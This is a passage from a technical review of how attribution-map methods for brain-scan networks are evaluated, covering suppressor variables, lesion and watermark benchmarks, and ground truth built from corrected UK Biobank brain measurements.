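Finally, a map could be correct in the sense that people make better decisions with it than without it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) has a similar requirement. It defines an explanation as provably correct information that also measurably helps a particular group of people understand something. But a map can help without being faithful. Printing the same drawing of a brain with the hippocampus outlined next to every scan might improve a trainee's diagnoses by reminding them where to look, though the drawing has nothing to do with the network. Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that a map will help. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI, and one in which people accepted the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Usefulness also depends on the user. For example, a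 map of the bright band is more valuable to a developer who can rebalance the data than to a doctor who needs a diagnosis today. Studies that ask experts whether a map looks right measure plausibility, rather than usefulness or faithfulness.

### An input that helps without being informative

The band is both something the network uses and something associated with the diagnosis. These two properties separate when a network uses a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the target by itself but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work through an example with two inputs:

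$$x_1=z+d,\qquad x_2=d,\qquad y=z$$

As a rough example, let the inputs be hippocampal volume, $x_1$, and head size, $x_2 = d$. The target, $y = z$, is how well the hippocampal tissue has survived a disease. Hippocampal volume depends on both $z$ and $d$. Assume that $z$ and $d$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so all values are relative to the average person.

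Head size has no correlation with the target, since $\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,y)=\mathrm{Cov}(d,z)=0$. Someone who knew only a person's head size could do no better than guess the average, with a mean squared error of 1. With hippocampal volume alone, the best prediction is $x_1/2$, and the error is $\tfrac12$, because a small hippocampus may be a damaged one or may simply belong to a small head. With both inputs the prediction is perfect:

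$$f=x_1-x_2=(z+d)-d=z$$

The gradient of this predictor is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so head size appears as important as the hippocampus on a map of absolute values. If the second input recorded head size at half strength, so that $x_2=d/2$, the best predictor would be $x_1-2x_2$, and the gradient for $x_2$ would be twice that for $x_1$ in absolute value. Looking only at the inputs with the most relevance would then favor head size over the hippocampus.

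Input × Gradient gives $x_1$ the value $z+d$ and $x_2$ the value $-d$. The table shows two people whose tissue has survived equally well ($z=1$). Person A has a large head ($d=2$) and person B a small one ($d=-2$). The output is 1 for both.

| Method | $x_1$, person A | $x_2$, person A | $x_1$, person B | $x_2$, person B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Input × Gradient, LRP-0, or Integrated Gradients and DeepLift with a baseline of zeros | 3 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
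| LRP with z-plus | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Input × Gradient gives the suppressor, head size ($x_2$), negative relevance in A and positive relevance in B. These values cancel when averaged over many people, but their absolute values do not, averaging about 0.8 for $x_2$ and about 1.1 for $x_1$. The z-plus rule drops negative contributions, but this does not solve the problem, because head size makes the only positive contribution in B and so receives all the relevance.

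Suppressors are probably common in medical data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can use sex to correct the marker. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a recording from an unaffected region to remove noise. The corrected IDPs that Siegel and colleagues use as prediction targets have the same structure as the head-size example, because regression has removed what a regional measurement shares with the rest of the brain.

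### The case for calling it a false positive

Haufe, Wilming and their co-authors consider any importance given to $x_2$ a false positive. They argue that when a method marks a brain region as important for predicting a neurological disease, readers will usually assume the region is correlated with the disease, or even causes it. Wilming and colleagues therefore treat association with the target as the minimum requirement for an important input. Haufe and colleagues add that the common uses of explanations all depend on this association. A scientist looking for a biomarker needs an input that carries information about the disease. A doctor who checks a model against medical knowledge may reject a good model if the map marks something unrelated to the disease. Someone looking for a treatment would gain nothing by changing $x_2$, because it has no effect on $y$.

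They also argue that interpreting a model requires knowing how its inputs relate to each other. The weights 1 and −1 remove noise in this example, but if the two inputs were independent and each carried information about the target, the same weights would combine two pieces of evidence. Most attribution methods use only the model and one data point, so they give the same values in both cases.

Haufe and colleagues even question whether the model "uses" $x_2$ at all. If a person had a larger head but equally healthy tissue, $x_1$ and $x_2$ would rise by the same amount and the output would not change. The output is statistically independent of head size because the model takes head size into account.

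The usual tests of faithfulness would not reveal the problem. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the prediction error from 0 to 1, and setting $x_1$ to zero raises it to 2. A test that removes inputs and measures the increase in error would therefore rate head size half as important as the hippocampus, and a method that marks head size would pass. Wilming and colleagues derive similar results for permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values between people, and show that LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all give importance to the suppressor.

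The methods that assign no attribution to $x_2$ use the training data. The simplest, called Pattern, computes the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the example, $\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,f)=1$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,f)=0$.

To measure how common such false positives are, Wilming and colleagues created 8-by-8-pixel images in two classes. A signal that differs between the classes appears as blobs in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, which varies randomly regardless of class, occupies the upper left and upper right corners. A classifier can use the upper right corner to estimate the distractor and subtract it from the upper left, so the upper right corner contains suppressors. Any relevance assigned there is false by their definition. Correlated noise covers the whole image. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained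 linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strongest.

The score was the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets more relevance than a randomly chosen pixel without signal. Guessing would score 0.5. LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at about 0.6 even with a strong signal. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. Pattern scored close to perfect, as did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the same idea to neural networks. LRP and the permutation methods gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which holds no signal, than to the lower left corner, which holds only signal and noise.

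This is good evidence that suppressors can dominate a map even when a classifier is simple and accurate, but weaker evidence that Pattern is the better method. The ground truth consists of the pixels that covary with the class, and Pattern computes covariances, so its high score is nearly guaranteed. Wilming and colleagues also noticed that PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced much the same map for a single image as for the whole data set, and that the map barely resembled the image it was supposed to explain. A doctor would learn little from such a map about why a network gave a particular patient a diagnosis.

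### What happens in non-linear problems

*XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the benchmark to problems that a linear model can't solve. Its images contain tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from Tetris, on three kinds of background: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels vary together, so background pixels can help a network subtract the noise that covers a shape. The benchmark compares 16 attribution methods on three network designs. In some settings, an edge filter that ignores the network scored better than most of the methods. High scores can therefore come from the shapes' sharp outlines, a problem that Clark and colleagues later examined by adding watermarks to photographs.

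One of the tasks shows a problem with applying the statistical association property to one pixel at a time. Every image contains two shapes, each either brighter or darker than its surroundings, and the class depends on whether they match. The ground truth is the pixels in both shapes. But each shape is bright equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Every pixel would therefore count as unimportant, even though the two shapes together completely determine the class.

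Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept this point. They discuss a target that is the product of two independent inputs. If each input is 1 or −1 with equal probability, neither says anything about the target alone, and together they determine it. Looking at inputs separately is therefore not enough, but looking at them together lets suppressors back in. Their example is a glucose test for diabetes in which the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast:

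$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

Here $G$ is the measured glucose, $C$ the carbohydrates eaten, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. A breakfast with 100 grams of carbohydrates raises the reading as much as diabetes does. Among people with the same reading, those who ate more carbohydrates are therefore less likely to have diabetes, and Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative relevance. A reader might wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose calculating what would happen if someone set the other inputs to given values, instead of observing them, which removes the relevance of carbohydrates. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what. Such a diagram is easy to draw for glucose and breakfast, but nobody has one for the millions of voxels in a brain scan.

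Gjølbye and colleagues try to partly meet both standards without a causal diagram. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one image. It then measures how each input varies with that linear model's output across similar training images. An input that doesn't vary with the output gets no relevance. They use the model's output instead of the true label because using the label would explain the task rather than the model.

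They test the idea on a small problem with the inputs $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, where the class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best classifier uses the sign of $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$. The gradient of this product with respect to $x_3$ is $s_1-s_2$, which is almost never zero, so gradient maps highlight $x_3$ even though it is a suppressor. PatternLocal assigns $x_3$ almost no importance. It also outperformed the other methods on *XAI-TRIS*. However, it requires enough similar training images and a simplified version of the input, such as a few hundred patches instead of individual pixels.

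### The case for marking it

The predictor in the head-size example is $x_1-x_2$, so a map that leaves out $x_2$ describes a different predictor. One condition that Sundararajan and colleagues set for attribution methods is that if a scan differs from the baseline in a single input and the outputs differ, that input must receive some relevance. Person A, with the values (3, 2), differs from a baseline of (3, 0) only in head size, and the output is 1 instead of 3, so a method that gives head size no relevance violates the condition. Haufe and colleagues regard such conditions as meaningful sanity checks that don't establish whether an explanation is correct or useful.

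The negative relevance is also informative if it is read as a conditional relationship. Among people with the same hippocampal volume, those with larger heads have lost more tissue, and the −1 in the gradient expresses this. Wilming and colleagues don't dispute that such relationships exist, but they think these are often of little practical interest and need a different interpretation from a direct association.

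In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right standard depends on the application. They compare two kinds of Shapley value. Interventional Shapley values are computed by changing some inputs while ignoring their correlations with the rest. For a linear model, they equal the weight times the input's distance from its mean, which in the head-size example is the same as Input × Gradient. Observational Shapley values take the correlations into account, so an input the model never uses can receive credit because it is correlated with one the model does use.

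For rejected loan applicants who want to know what to change, Chen and colleagues recommend interventional values. They trained a model on data from a lending platform, then set each applicant's features to their averages one at a time, starting with the most important, and recorded the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much further when interventional values determined the order. For biology, they recommend observational values. Using the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They found more of the 40 with observational values, because the model often relied on only one gene from a group of similar ones.

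Each experiment favours the standard built into its measure of success, much as Wilming's benchmark favours Pattern. The loan experiment measures changes in the model's output, and the gene experiment counts real causes. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that the choice of standard should depend on the application. They consider faithfulness to the model best for most uses of explainable AI. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats their distinction between the two kinds of value.

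An explanation that is "true to the data" in Chen's sense can still fail Haufe and colleagues' criterion. For person A, the expected output is 1.5 when only $x_1=3$ is known and 1 when head size is added, a change of −0.5. If head size is known first, it does not change the expected output. The observational Shapley value averages these two changes and gives head size −0.25. This is much smaller in magnitude than the −2 from Input × Gradient, but it is still a false positive under the statistical association property.

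### Finding biomarkers and debugging models

Haufe and colleagues' standard is better for finding biomarkers. A map that marks head size could lead a researcher to study head size as a sign of the disease, even if the map is faithful to the model.

To debug the model, a developer needs to know about $x_2$. If a new hospital's software overestimates head size by one unit, every prediction there will be too low by one unit, and a map that gives $x_2$ no relevance won't help the developer find the cause. But a faithful map can also mislead the developer. If they decide that a model of hippocampal damage shouldn't use head size and retrain it without that input, the error rises from 0 to ½. Clark and colleagues warn against such corrections. They also point out that a model that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime might include race or sex only to remove their influence from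 other inputs, which may be desirable. A developer can't distinguish this use from discrimination by looking at the map alone.

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues allow for several notions of correctness. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs, a doctor who worries about artefacts and a regulator who looks for discrimination ask different questions, and no current method answers all of them. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know, turn it into a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it against ground truth. This leaves room for faithfulness as one of several goals. They still disagree with Chen and colleagues, mostly about the default. Chen and colleagues would usually explain the model, while Haufe and colleagues think that explaining the model alone is not enough for people's purposes, including debugging.

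A partial solution is to use a faithful map and then test whether each marked input is associated with the target by itself. In the head-size example, the map marks both inputs and the test finds an association only for $x_1$, which identifies $x_2$ as a likely suppressor. The test is less helpful with brain scans, because distant regions vary together. In a sample of 26,686 people, the size of Siegel and colleagues' training set, a correlation of about 0.012 is significant at the 5% level before any correction for multiple tests, so almost every region could pass. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors will rarely be perfectly uncorrelated with the target, and that it is then unclear how much importance they should receive.

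## Ground truth made by altering the image

Correlations between brain regions make it hard to say which region a map of a real scan should mark. The older way around this problem is to add a signal to the image. Researchers add lesions to a random subset of images and train a network to tell the altered images from the rest. Because the choice is random, the network can't use head size, age or the scanner as a clue, so any accuracy above chance must come from the lesions. The researchers know where they put each lesion, so they can check whether the maps mark it.

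### The same lesions on two backgrounds

Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, built a test of this kind with two-dimensional images of 140 by 192 pixels. Images in one class had no lesions, and each image in the other had two round, soft-edged lesions ten pixels wide. They added the lesions by multiplying the image by a lesion map. One data set used slices of real MRI scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large American imaging study. The other used Perlin noise, a computer-generated pattern of cloudy blotches, cut to the outline of a brain. The lesions had the same positions in both data sets, so only the background differed.

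They trained a network with eight convolutional layers on 42,000 images. Its accuracy on new images, averaged over three training runs, was 98% with noise backgrounds and 94% with brain slices. They computed maps for 200 images with eight attribution methods. The plain gradient scored fairly well on both backgrounds. LRP with its basic rule scored well on brain slices but less well on noise, while PatternNet, which had done so well on Wilming and colleagues' linear data, was better on noise than on brain slices. The maps from PatternNet, Guided Backpropagation and its forerunner DeconvNet mostly reproduced the background. Although the lesions were identical, a ranking of the methods on one background would not have reliably predicted their ranking on the other.

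The reason the background matters so much is less clear. Budding and colleagues suspect that some methods are sensitive to simple image features, such as edges. But they computed the maps from only the best of the three networks for each background, and the two networks they used may have learned to detect lesions in different ways.

The locations of the lesions also don't show which pixels the network uses. The network can classify an image correctly by detecting only one of the two lesions, and it probably has to compare a spot with its surroundings to detect that the brightness is wrong. A faithful map could therefore miss one lesion and mark some healthy tissue. Maps for images without lesions are even harder to judge. On these images, the gradient, basic LRP and PatternAttribution sometimes marked lesions that did not exist, mostly on brain slices. These marks may not be errors, because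 a network that detects lesions also has to distinguish them from places that resemble them.

### A ring that grows old

A benchmark for brain age needs a signal that grows with age, because ageing is gradual. Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Human Neuroimaging*, simulated such a signal before they applied LRP to networks trained on scans of about 2,000 people. They drew 2,000 two-dimensional rings on a black background, with brightness similar to that of T1 scans, and gave each ring an age between 20 and 80. The inner and outer edges wore away steadily with age, imitating larger ventricles and a shrinking cortex. Bright lesions also accumulated inside the ring from the age of 40. Both kinds of damage varied randomly between rings of the same age.

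A two-dimensional version of their brain-age network estimated a ring's age with an average error of 2.80 years. They fixed the constant in its last layer at the mean age, so that the relevance accounts for the difference from the mean:

$$\text{predicted age}\approx 51.1+\sum_i R_i$$

In older rings, LRP gave positive relevance to the worn edges and lesions. It gave intact tissue mostly negative relevance, since the absence of damage is evidence that a ring is young. If the ground-truth mask covered only the damage, this negative relevance would count as an error, even though it correctly explains a low prediction. For a continuous target, the ground truth arguably includes every place where damage could have occurred.

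LRP was less reliable about exact positions. Relevance often had the same sign over a large area, and single pixels or small patches inside it could have the wrong sign. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this happens because pooling and convolutional layers combine information from increasingly large areas, and they advise caution in interpreting local relevance.

They recorded the position of all the damage but judged the maps only by eye, and tested no other attribution method. The simulation shows that LRP can produce sensible maps for a regression task, but not how accurate those maps are. The rings also all have much the same shape, so the simulation leaves out the anatomical differences that make real brains difficult.

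### Changing the score instead of the image

A benchmark can also keep real lesions and invent the quantity the network must predict. *Individualized lesion-symptom mapping using explainable artificial intelligence* (Offenberg, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) did this with white matter lesions from 821 memory clinic patients. Its networks received a 3D map for each patient, with 1 for damaged voxels and 0 elsewhere. The practical aim was to find which lesions impair a patient's thinking. Nobody knows which lesions affect a patient's real test scores, which also depend on education and other kinds of brain damage.

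They therefore placed three cubes in the brain, each ten millimetres on a side, choosing at random among places where at least ten patients had a lesion in every voxel. A patient's simulated score depends on the share $L_k$ of each cube that lesions fill:

$$\text{score}=w_1L_1+w_2L_2+w_3L_3$$

The weights were equal at first, and the scores ranged from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more damage. A small convolutional network predicted the scores almost perfectly ($R^2=0.96$). Offenberg and colleagues computed the maps by occlusion, blanking out cubes five voxels wide.

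This design removes a weakness of added lesions. If the only lesion in an image is the one that matters, a method can do well by marking anything unusual. Offenberg's patients have many lesions, all with the same value of 1, and only those inside the cubes affect the score, so a method that simply marked lesions would also mark those that don't matter. In the individual maps Offenberg and colleagues show, relevance fell mainly on lesions in the cubes and hardly at all on those far away. When they doubled and then quadrupled the weight of the second cube, its relevance rose too. These results are better evidence that a map reflects what the network has learned than finding a single added lesion would be.

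The maps were imprecise at the borders of the cubes, and most of the strong false positives lay just outside the cubes. The ratio of relevance inside the cubes to relevance outside rose 17-fold when Offenberg and colleagues enlarged the cubes by five millimetres. They think the sliding window used for occlusion may have shifted the relevance by a few voxels.

Using real lesions also reintroduces correlations between locations, because people with lesions in one place tend to have them elsewhere. Total lesion volume alone explained 73% of the variance in the simulated scores, but only 1.3% in the patients' real scores for attention and planning. A network could therefore predict the simulated scores fairly well by adding up all the lesions, in which case relevance outside the cubes might be faithful. Offenberg and colleagues made the task more realistic by adding random noise to the scores.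 At the highest noise level, total volume explained 6% of the variance, but the ratio of relevance inside the cubes to relevance outside fell from 1.02 to less than 0.01. The network's predictions had also deteriorated, so occlusion may have had little left to detect, and the lower ratio does not show that it failed.

Even a known formula does not determine how much relevance each region should get. When the cubes had equal weights, the second received less relevance than the third, probably because fewer patients had lesions there, so the network had fewer examples to learn from.

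### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Offenberg and colleagues' design separates lesions that matter from lesions that merely stand out. Clark and colleagues examined this distinction directly in February 2026, starting from a well-known demonstration in which LRP marked a photographer's watermark on pictures that a network had to sort into horses and cars. The watermark was more common in one class, so researchers took the map as proof that LRP can expose a shortcut. But LRP might have marked the watermark even if it had been equally common in both classes, because it is conspicuous.

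The experiment used no brain scans. It used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, 128 by 128 pixels in size, and a translucent bright logo with text. Clark and colleagues prepared three versions of the training data:

- no picture had the watermark;
- 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had it, so it was a clue to the class;
- half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it said nothing about the class.

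They used one convolutional network design throughout, with three rounds of convolution and pooling followed by two fully connected layers. For each version of the data, they trained 25 networks, with five random starts on each of five random splits. Networks trained on data where the watermark was more common in one class used it as a clue. Their area under the ROC curve was 0.92 on images with the same bias, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the balanced data stayed close to 0.89 on all the test sets.

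Clark and colleagues then took test pictures with and without the watermark and computed maps with five methods at their default settings. They measured the relative importance of the watermarked area:

$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\text{mean absolute relevance per watermark pixel}}{\text{mean absolute relevance per pixel of the whole image}}$$

If the maps showed what the networks had learned, this number should be much higher when the watermark was a clue than when it was not. For comparison, they also treated the picture itself as a map, along with the output of a Laplace filter, which detects edges without any network. The table gives the averages for pictures with the watermark. Gradient SHAP is related to Integrated Gradients and samples random points between a baseline and the image.

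| Method | Watermark was a clue | Watermark was not a clue | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution (DeconvNet) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, alpha2-beta1 rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Laplace edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| The picture itself | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

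Without the watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2 with every method and every kind of network. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the score, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained only 2 or 3%. The effect of training was in the expected direction and highly significant, but far too small to tell from a single map whether the network had taken a shortcut. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

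The highest scores came from networks that had never seen a watermark, so unfamiliar features seem to receive extra relevance. A developer who saw such a map could easily conclude that the network had learned to rely on watermarks, when its training data contained none.

Clark and colleagues then reversed the brightness code, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. This didn't change the information in the images, and networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP's epsilon rule, the watermark now lowered the relevance of its area instead of raising it, even in networks that relied on it. Integrated Gradients changed in the same way for two of the three kinds of network but showed no clear shift for networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and alpha2-beta1 still assigned more relevance to the area when the watermark was present. The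 edge filter does the same, because reversing the code doesn't move any edges.

Much of this reversal comes from multiplying by the input, which also kept the black ball off the map. A bright watermark is far from zero under the normal code but close to zero under the reversed code.

A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, changed the lightness of whole pictures. Every method except Deconvolution assigned more relevance to the lightness values in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whether or not lightness had been a clue in training.

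Clark and colleagues conclude that simple properties of the test image dominate the maps, largely independently of the network. The evidence that these properties dominate is strong, but the claim about the network goes a little too far. A network can respond to a watermark that is unrelated to the class, because it may have to subtract the watermark to recognize the animal underneath, much as the predictor in the earlier example subtracts head size. Networks trained without watermarks also did slightly worse when half of the test pictures had one (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark did affect their outputs, and some of the relevance it received may be faithful. Clark and colleagues report the networks' accuracy, but not how much adding a watermark changed each output, which would help to distinguish faithful relevance from an effect of the image alone. The result with the reversed code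 is harder to explain as faithful relevance, because the same visible pattern gained relevance under one code and lost it under the other.

These results come from one type of network and from photographs, so the numbers may not carry over to a deep three-dimensional network. They still raise a serious concern about lesion benchmarks. An edge filter would mark a bright synthetic lesion on darker tissue, so a method could score well by marking the lesion without reflecting anything the network has learned. Clark and colleagues say that such lesions may inflate scores, and they call for benchmarks whose informative features blend into the background.

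Their controls would be easy to add to a lesion benchmark. The raw scan and an edge-filtered copy can be scored as if they were attribution maps, and if a method scores no higher than these, its score is not evidence that it explains the network. Repeating the test with reversed brightness would reveal methods that depend on how brightness is coded. A benchmark could also put equally bright lesions in both classes and let only their position or shape determine the class, so that brightness alone no longer identifies the lesions that matter.

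### Scans from before and after a diagnosis

The signal can come from real disease instead of being drawn. Some people were scanned when they had mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in mental abilities, and again after they developed Alzheimer's disease. Subtracting one scan from the other gives an image of what changed in that person's brain.

Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017) used such images to test VA-GAN in *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*. One network learns to alter an Alzheimer's scan as little as possible until a second network can't distinguish it from a scan of someone with mild impairment. The alteration serves as the map, which therefore doesn't explain a classifier. They chose this design because a classifier may use only some of a disease's effects if those are enough to classify the scan.

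The first demonstration used synthetic images. Every "patient" had a square in the centre and a second one at either the upper left or the lower right. The score was the normalised cross-correlation between the map and the true squares, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. VA-GAN scored 0.94 and Integrated Gradients 0.36. But the central square was enough to identify a patient, and the gradient-based maps focused on it. If the classifier ignored the other squares, a map that left them out was faithful to the classifier but scored lower because the ground truth included the whole disease effect.

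Baumgartner and colleagues trained their models on scans from a large American Alzheimer's study and found 50 people in their test set who had progressed to the disease. They rigidly aligned each person's two scans and subtracted one from the other to get a difference image. VA-GAN's maps had an average correlation of 0.27 with these images, compared with 0.13 for Integrated Gradients and 0.05 for Guided Backpropagation.

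The difference image only approximates the ground truth. Slight misalignment leaves false edges, and brightness can vary between sessions even on scanners of the same field strength. The person also ages between scans, so the image shows normal ageing along with the disease. Damage from before the first scan cancels out, although a network may use that damage to recognise the disease. Baumgartner and colleagues say it is hard to draw conclusions from these correlations.

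These scores can change greatly between studies. *ICAM* (Bass, da Silva and colleagues, 2020) later repeated the test on scans from the same Alzheimer's project, adding a new method that combines a classifier with an image generator. The new method scored 0.68, while VA-GAN scored 0.65 instead of the earlier 0.27, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.38 instead of 0.13. Bass and colleagues attribute the change in VA-GAN's results to stricter selection of scans, a smaller training set and small differences in processing. Because two such different methods both improved two- to threefold, cleaner difference images or a different way of scoring seem more likely causes than better maps. The ranking of methods within one study may still be informative, but the scores can't be compared between studies.

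### Artificial patterns or expert outlines

The main objection to altered images is that they measure how well a method finds artificial patterns, which may have little to do with finding disease. Budding and colleagues' results give this objection some support, because their rankings changed when only the background changed. Real disease differs from a round synthetic lesion in many more ways. Atrophy, for example, changes the shape of structures instead of adding an object.

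Experts can instead outline the disease on real scans, but the outlines depend on who draws them and what that person already knows. Clark and colleagues, citing Haufe's criticism of human annotation, point out that a method tuned to match such outlines may fail to reveal features the annotator didn't know about, even when the network uses them. Benchmarks based on annotation are therefore least useful for discovering new features. For example, if a network recognised tumours partly by the pressure they put on nearby tissue, a faithful map would mark that tissue and score lower because it lies outside the outline.

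Only synthetic data give full knowledge of which features carry information about the target, but even then the designer doesn't know which of those features the network uses. The squares in Baumgartner's images show how much this can matter. Using a single lesion per image removes much of the ambiguity, as does erasing each lesion in turn and recording whether the output changes.

With these precautions, failures are more informative than successes. If a lesion is the only difference between two classes and the network detects it reliably, a method that assigns relevance entirely elsewhere is a poor candidate for finding faint atrophy. A method that marks the lesion may have done so because the lesion is bright. Siegel and colleagues avoid the conspicuous pattern by leaving the scans unaltered and constructing the target from measurements of chosen regions. But the signal is then no longer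 placed at random, so correlations between brain regions become a problem again.

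## Ground truth made by constructing the prediction target

Siegel and colleagues trained their networks on ordinary scans of about 45,000 UK Biobank participants and changed only the number the networks had to predict. They took measurements of single brain regions and removed from each measurement whatever it shared with the rest of the brain. If the removal is complete, only that region carries information about the target, and its outline can serve as the ground truth for an attribution map. They also combined pairs of these targets into made-up diseases and, for a more realistic test, had a network predict the volume of white matter lesions.

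### From a measured volume to a corrected one

The prediction target is built from imaging-derived phenotypes (IDPs), which are numbers that software measures from a scan. UK Biobank calculates a large set of them for its participants. *Brain Imaging Documentation* (Smith, Alfaro-Almagro and Miller, 2024) describes IDPs ranging from total brain volume to the functional connectivity between two particular regions. Siegel and colleagues chose ten IDPs from T1 scans: the brightness of the pallidum and the putamen, two deep grey structures; the volumes of the hippocampus, the caudate, a lateral ventricle and the brain stem; the cortical thickness of two folds; and the surface area of two other folds. Each IDP except brain stem volume describes only one side of the brain.

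A network can estimate many of these numbers from proxy features, meaning features outside the target region that vary with the target. For example, the ventricles can serve as a proxy for the hippocampus. Some of the shared variation isn't anatomical. Smith and colleagues warn that the software gives systematically different cortical thickness values when it uses a FLAIR scan in addition to a T1 scan.

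Siegel and colleagues started with 99 IDPs of structures below the cortex to correct the volume of the left hippocampus. They removed all hippocampal measurements, including those for the right side, and ran a principal component analysis on the rest. Each principal component is a weighted sum of these measurements. The first varies most from person to person, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The leading components mostly reflect things that affect many structures at once, such as brain size, ageing and tissue contrast.

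A linear regression then finds the combination of the first $K$ components that best predicts hippocampal volume. The corrected IDP is the residual, the part of the volume that the regression can't explain:

$$\text{corrected IDP}=\text{IDP}-\Bigl(\hat\beta_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\beta_k\,\mathrm{PC}_k\Bigr)$$

A person with a high corrected value has a larger hippocampus than expected from the size of their other deep brain structures, but its absolute volume may not be large. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected values are abstract and that their clinical meaning needs more research. The procedure is the same for targets in the cortex, but starts from 444 cortical IDPs.

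Siegel and colleagues chose $K$, the number of components to remove, by eye, taking the value that seemed to localise the signal best. They usually raised it in steps of five, and at each step they mapped how the brightness of every voxel correlated with the corrected IDP across 5,000 people. For the brightness of the right pallidum, the uncorrected map shows significant correlations all over the brain. With three components removed, the correlations begin to concentrate around the pallidum, and with 15 they are confined to it. The chosen $K$ was between 15 and 75 for the volumes and the brightness of deep structures, 100 to 325 for cortical thickness, and 145 to 425 for cortical area.

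They list this subjective choice as a limitation. Using too few components leaves proxy features in place, while using too many also starts to remove the local signal. The gyrus rectus needed 425 of the fewer than 444 available components, so its correction went well beyond global effects such as head size and removed almost everything its area shared with the rest of the cortex, including its immediate neighbours.

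Other connections may survive the regression, because it removes only linear relationships with the measurements in the set, and the set used for deep structures contains no cortical measurements. The set also excludes the right hippocampus. Including it would have removed much of the signal of interest, because the left and right hippocampi usually resemble each other. Without it, the correction doesn't directly remove what the two share, so the right hippocampus could still be a proxy feature.

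### Two artificial diseases

Many diseases affect several parts of the brain at once. To imitate this, Siegel and colleagues defined two artificial diseases by assigning diagnoses to real, unaltered scans, each based on two corrected IDPs. Patients with the first disease have a large gyrus rectus area and a small caudate volume. Patients with the second have a thick postcentral gyrus (a fold near the top of the brain) and a small hippocampus. "Large" or "thick" means above the 60th percentile, and "small" means at or below the 40th. To make the groups easier to tell apart, they dropped everyone between these percentiles on either measurement. The remaining people without the disease were controls.

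If the two corrected IDPs are independent, these percentiles determine how many patients there should be. Each measurement excludes 20% of people, so $0.8\times0.8=64\%$ of the participants remain. Patients are in the top 40% on one measurement and the bottom 40% on the other, which makes $0.4\times0.4=16\%$ of all participants. Their share of the remaining sample is therefore

$$\frac{0.16}{0.64}=25\%$$

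For the first disease, 25.3% of people were patients (7,407 of 29,246), and for the second, 24.8% were (7,258 of 29,268). Both percentages are close enough to 25% that the difference could be due to chance.

The procedure did not guarantee this result, because Siegel and colleagues corrected the gyrus rectus with cortical measurements and the caudate with subcortical ones, so neither regression included the other region. If the two corrected IDPs had still shared some influence, such as head size, fewer people would have had one large and one small value. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, only about 18% of the sample would have been patients. The counts are therefore evidence that the correction worked for these pairs of regions, but they provide no evidence about the rest of the brain.

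The rule also means that a network needs both regions to classify people well. Among people with a large gyrus rectus, half are patients and half are controls, depending on the caudate. A network that measured only one region could do no better than classify everyone as a control, which is right 75% of the time. The trained networks did better, so they must have used information about both regions.

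The task depends on both regions, but the ground-truth mask combines them into one. A map that marked only the caudate would therefore lie entirely inside the mask but leave out half of the explanation.

These diseases resemble real ones in little beyond the form of the diagnosis. About one participant in six is a "patient", and these participants differ from the others because of ordinary variation between people, not damaged tissue. One of their two measurements is also unusually high, whereas a disease that shrinks the brain would lower both. Siegel and colleagues suggest that later work could define diseases in which an abnormality in any one of several regions is enough for a diagnosis. A good map would then have to mark different places in different patients.

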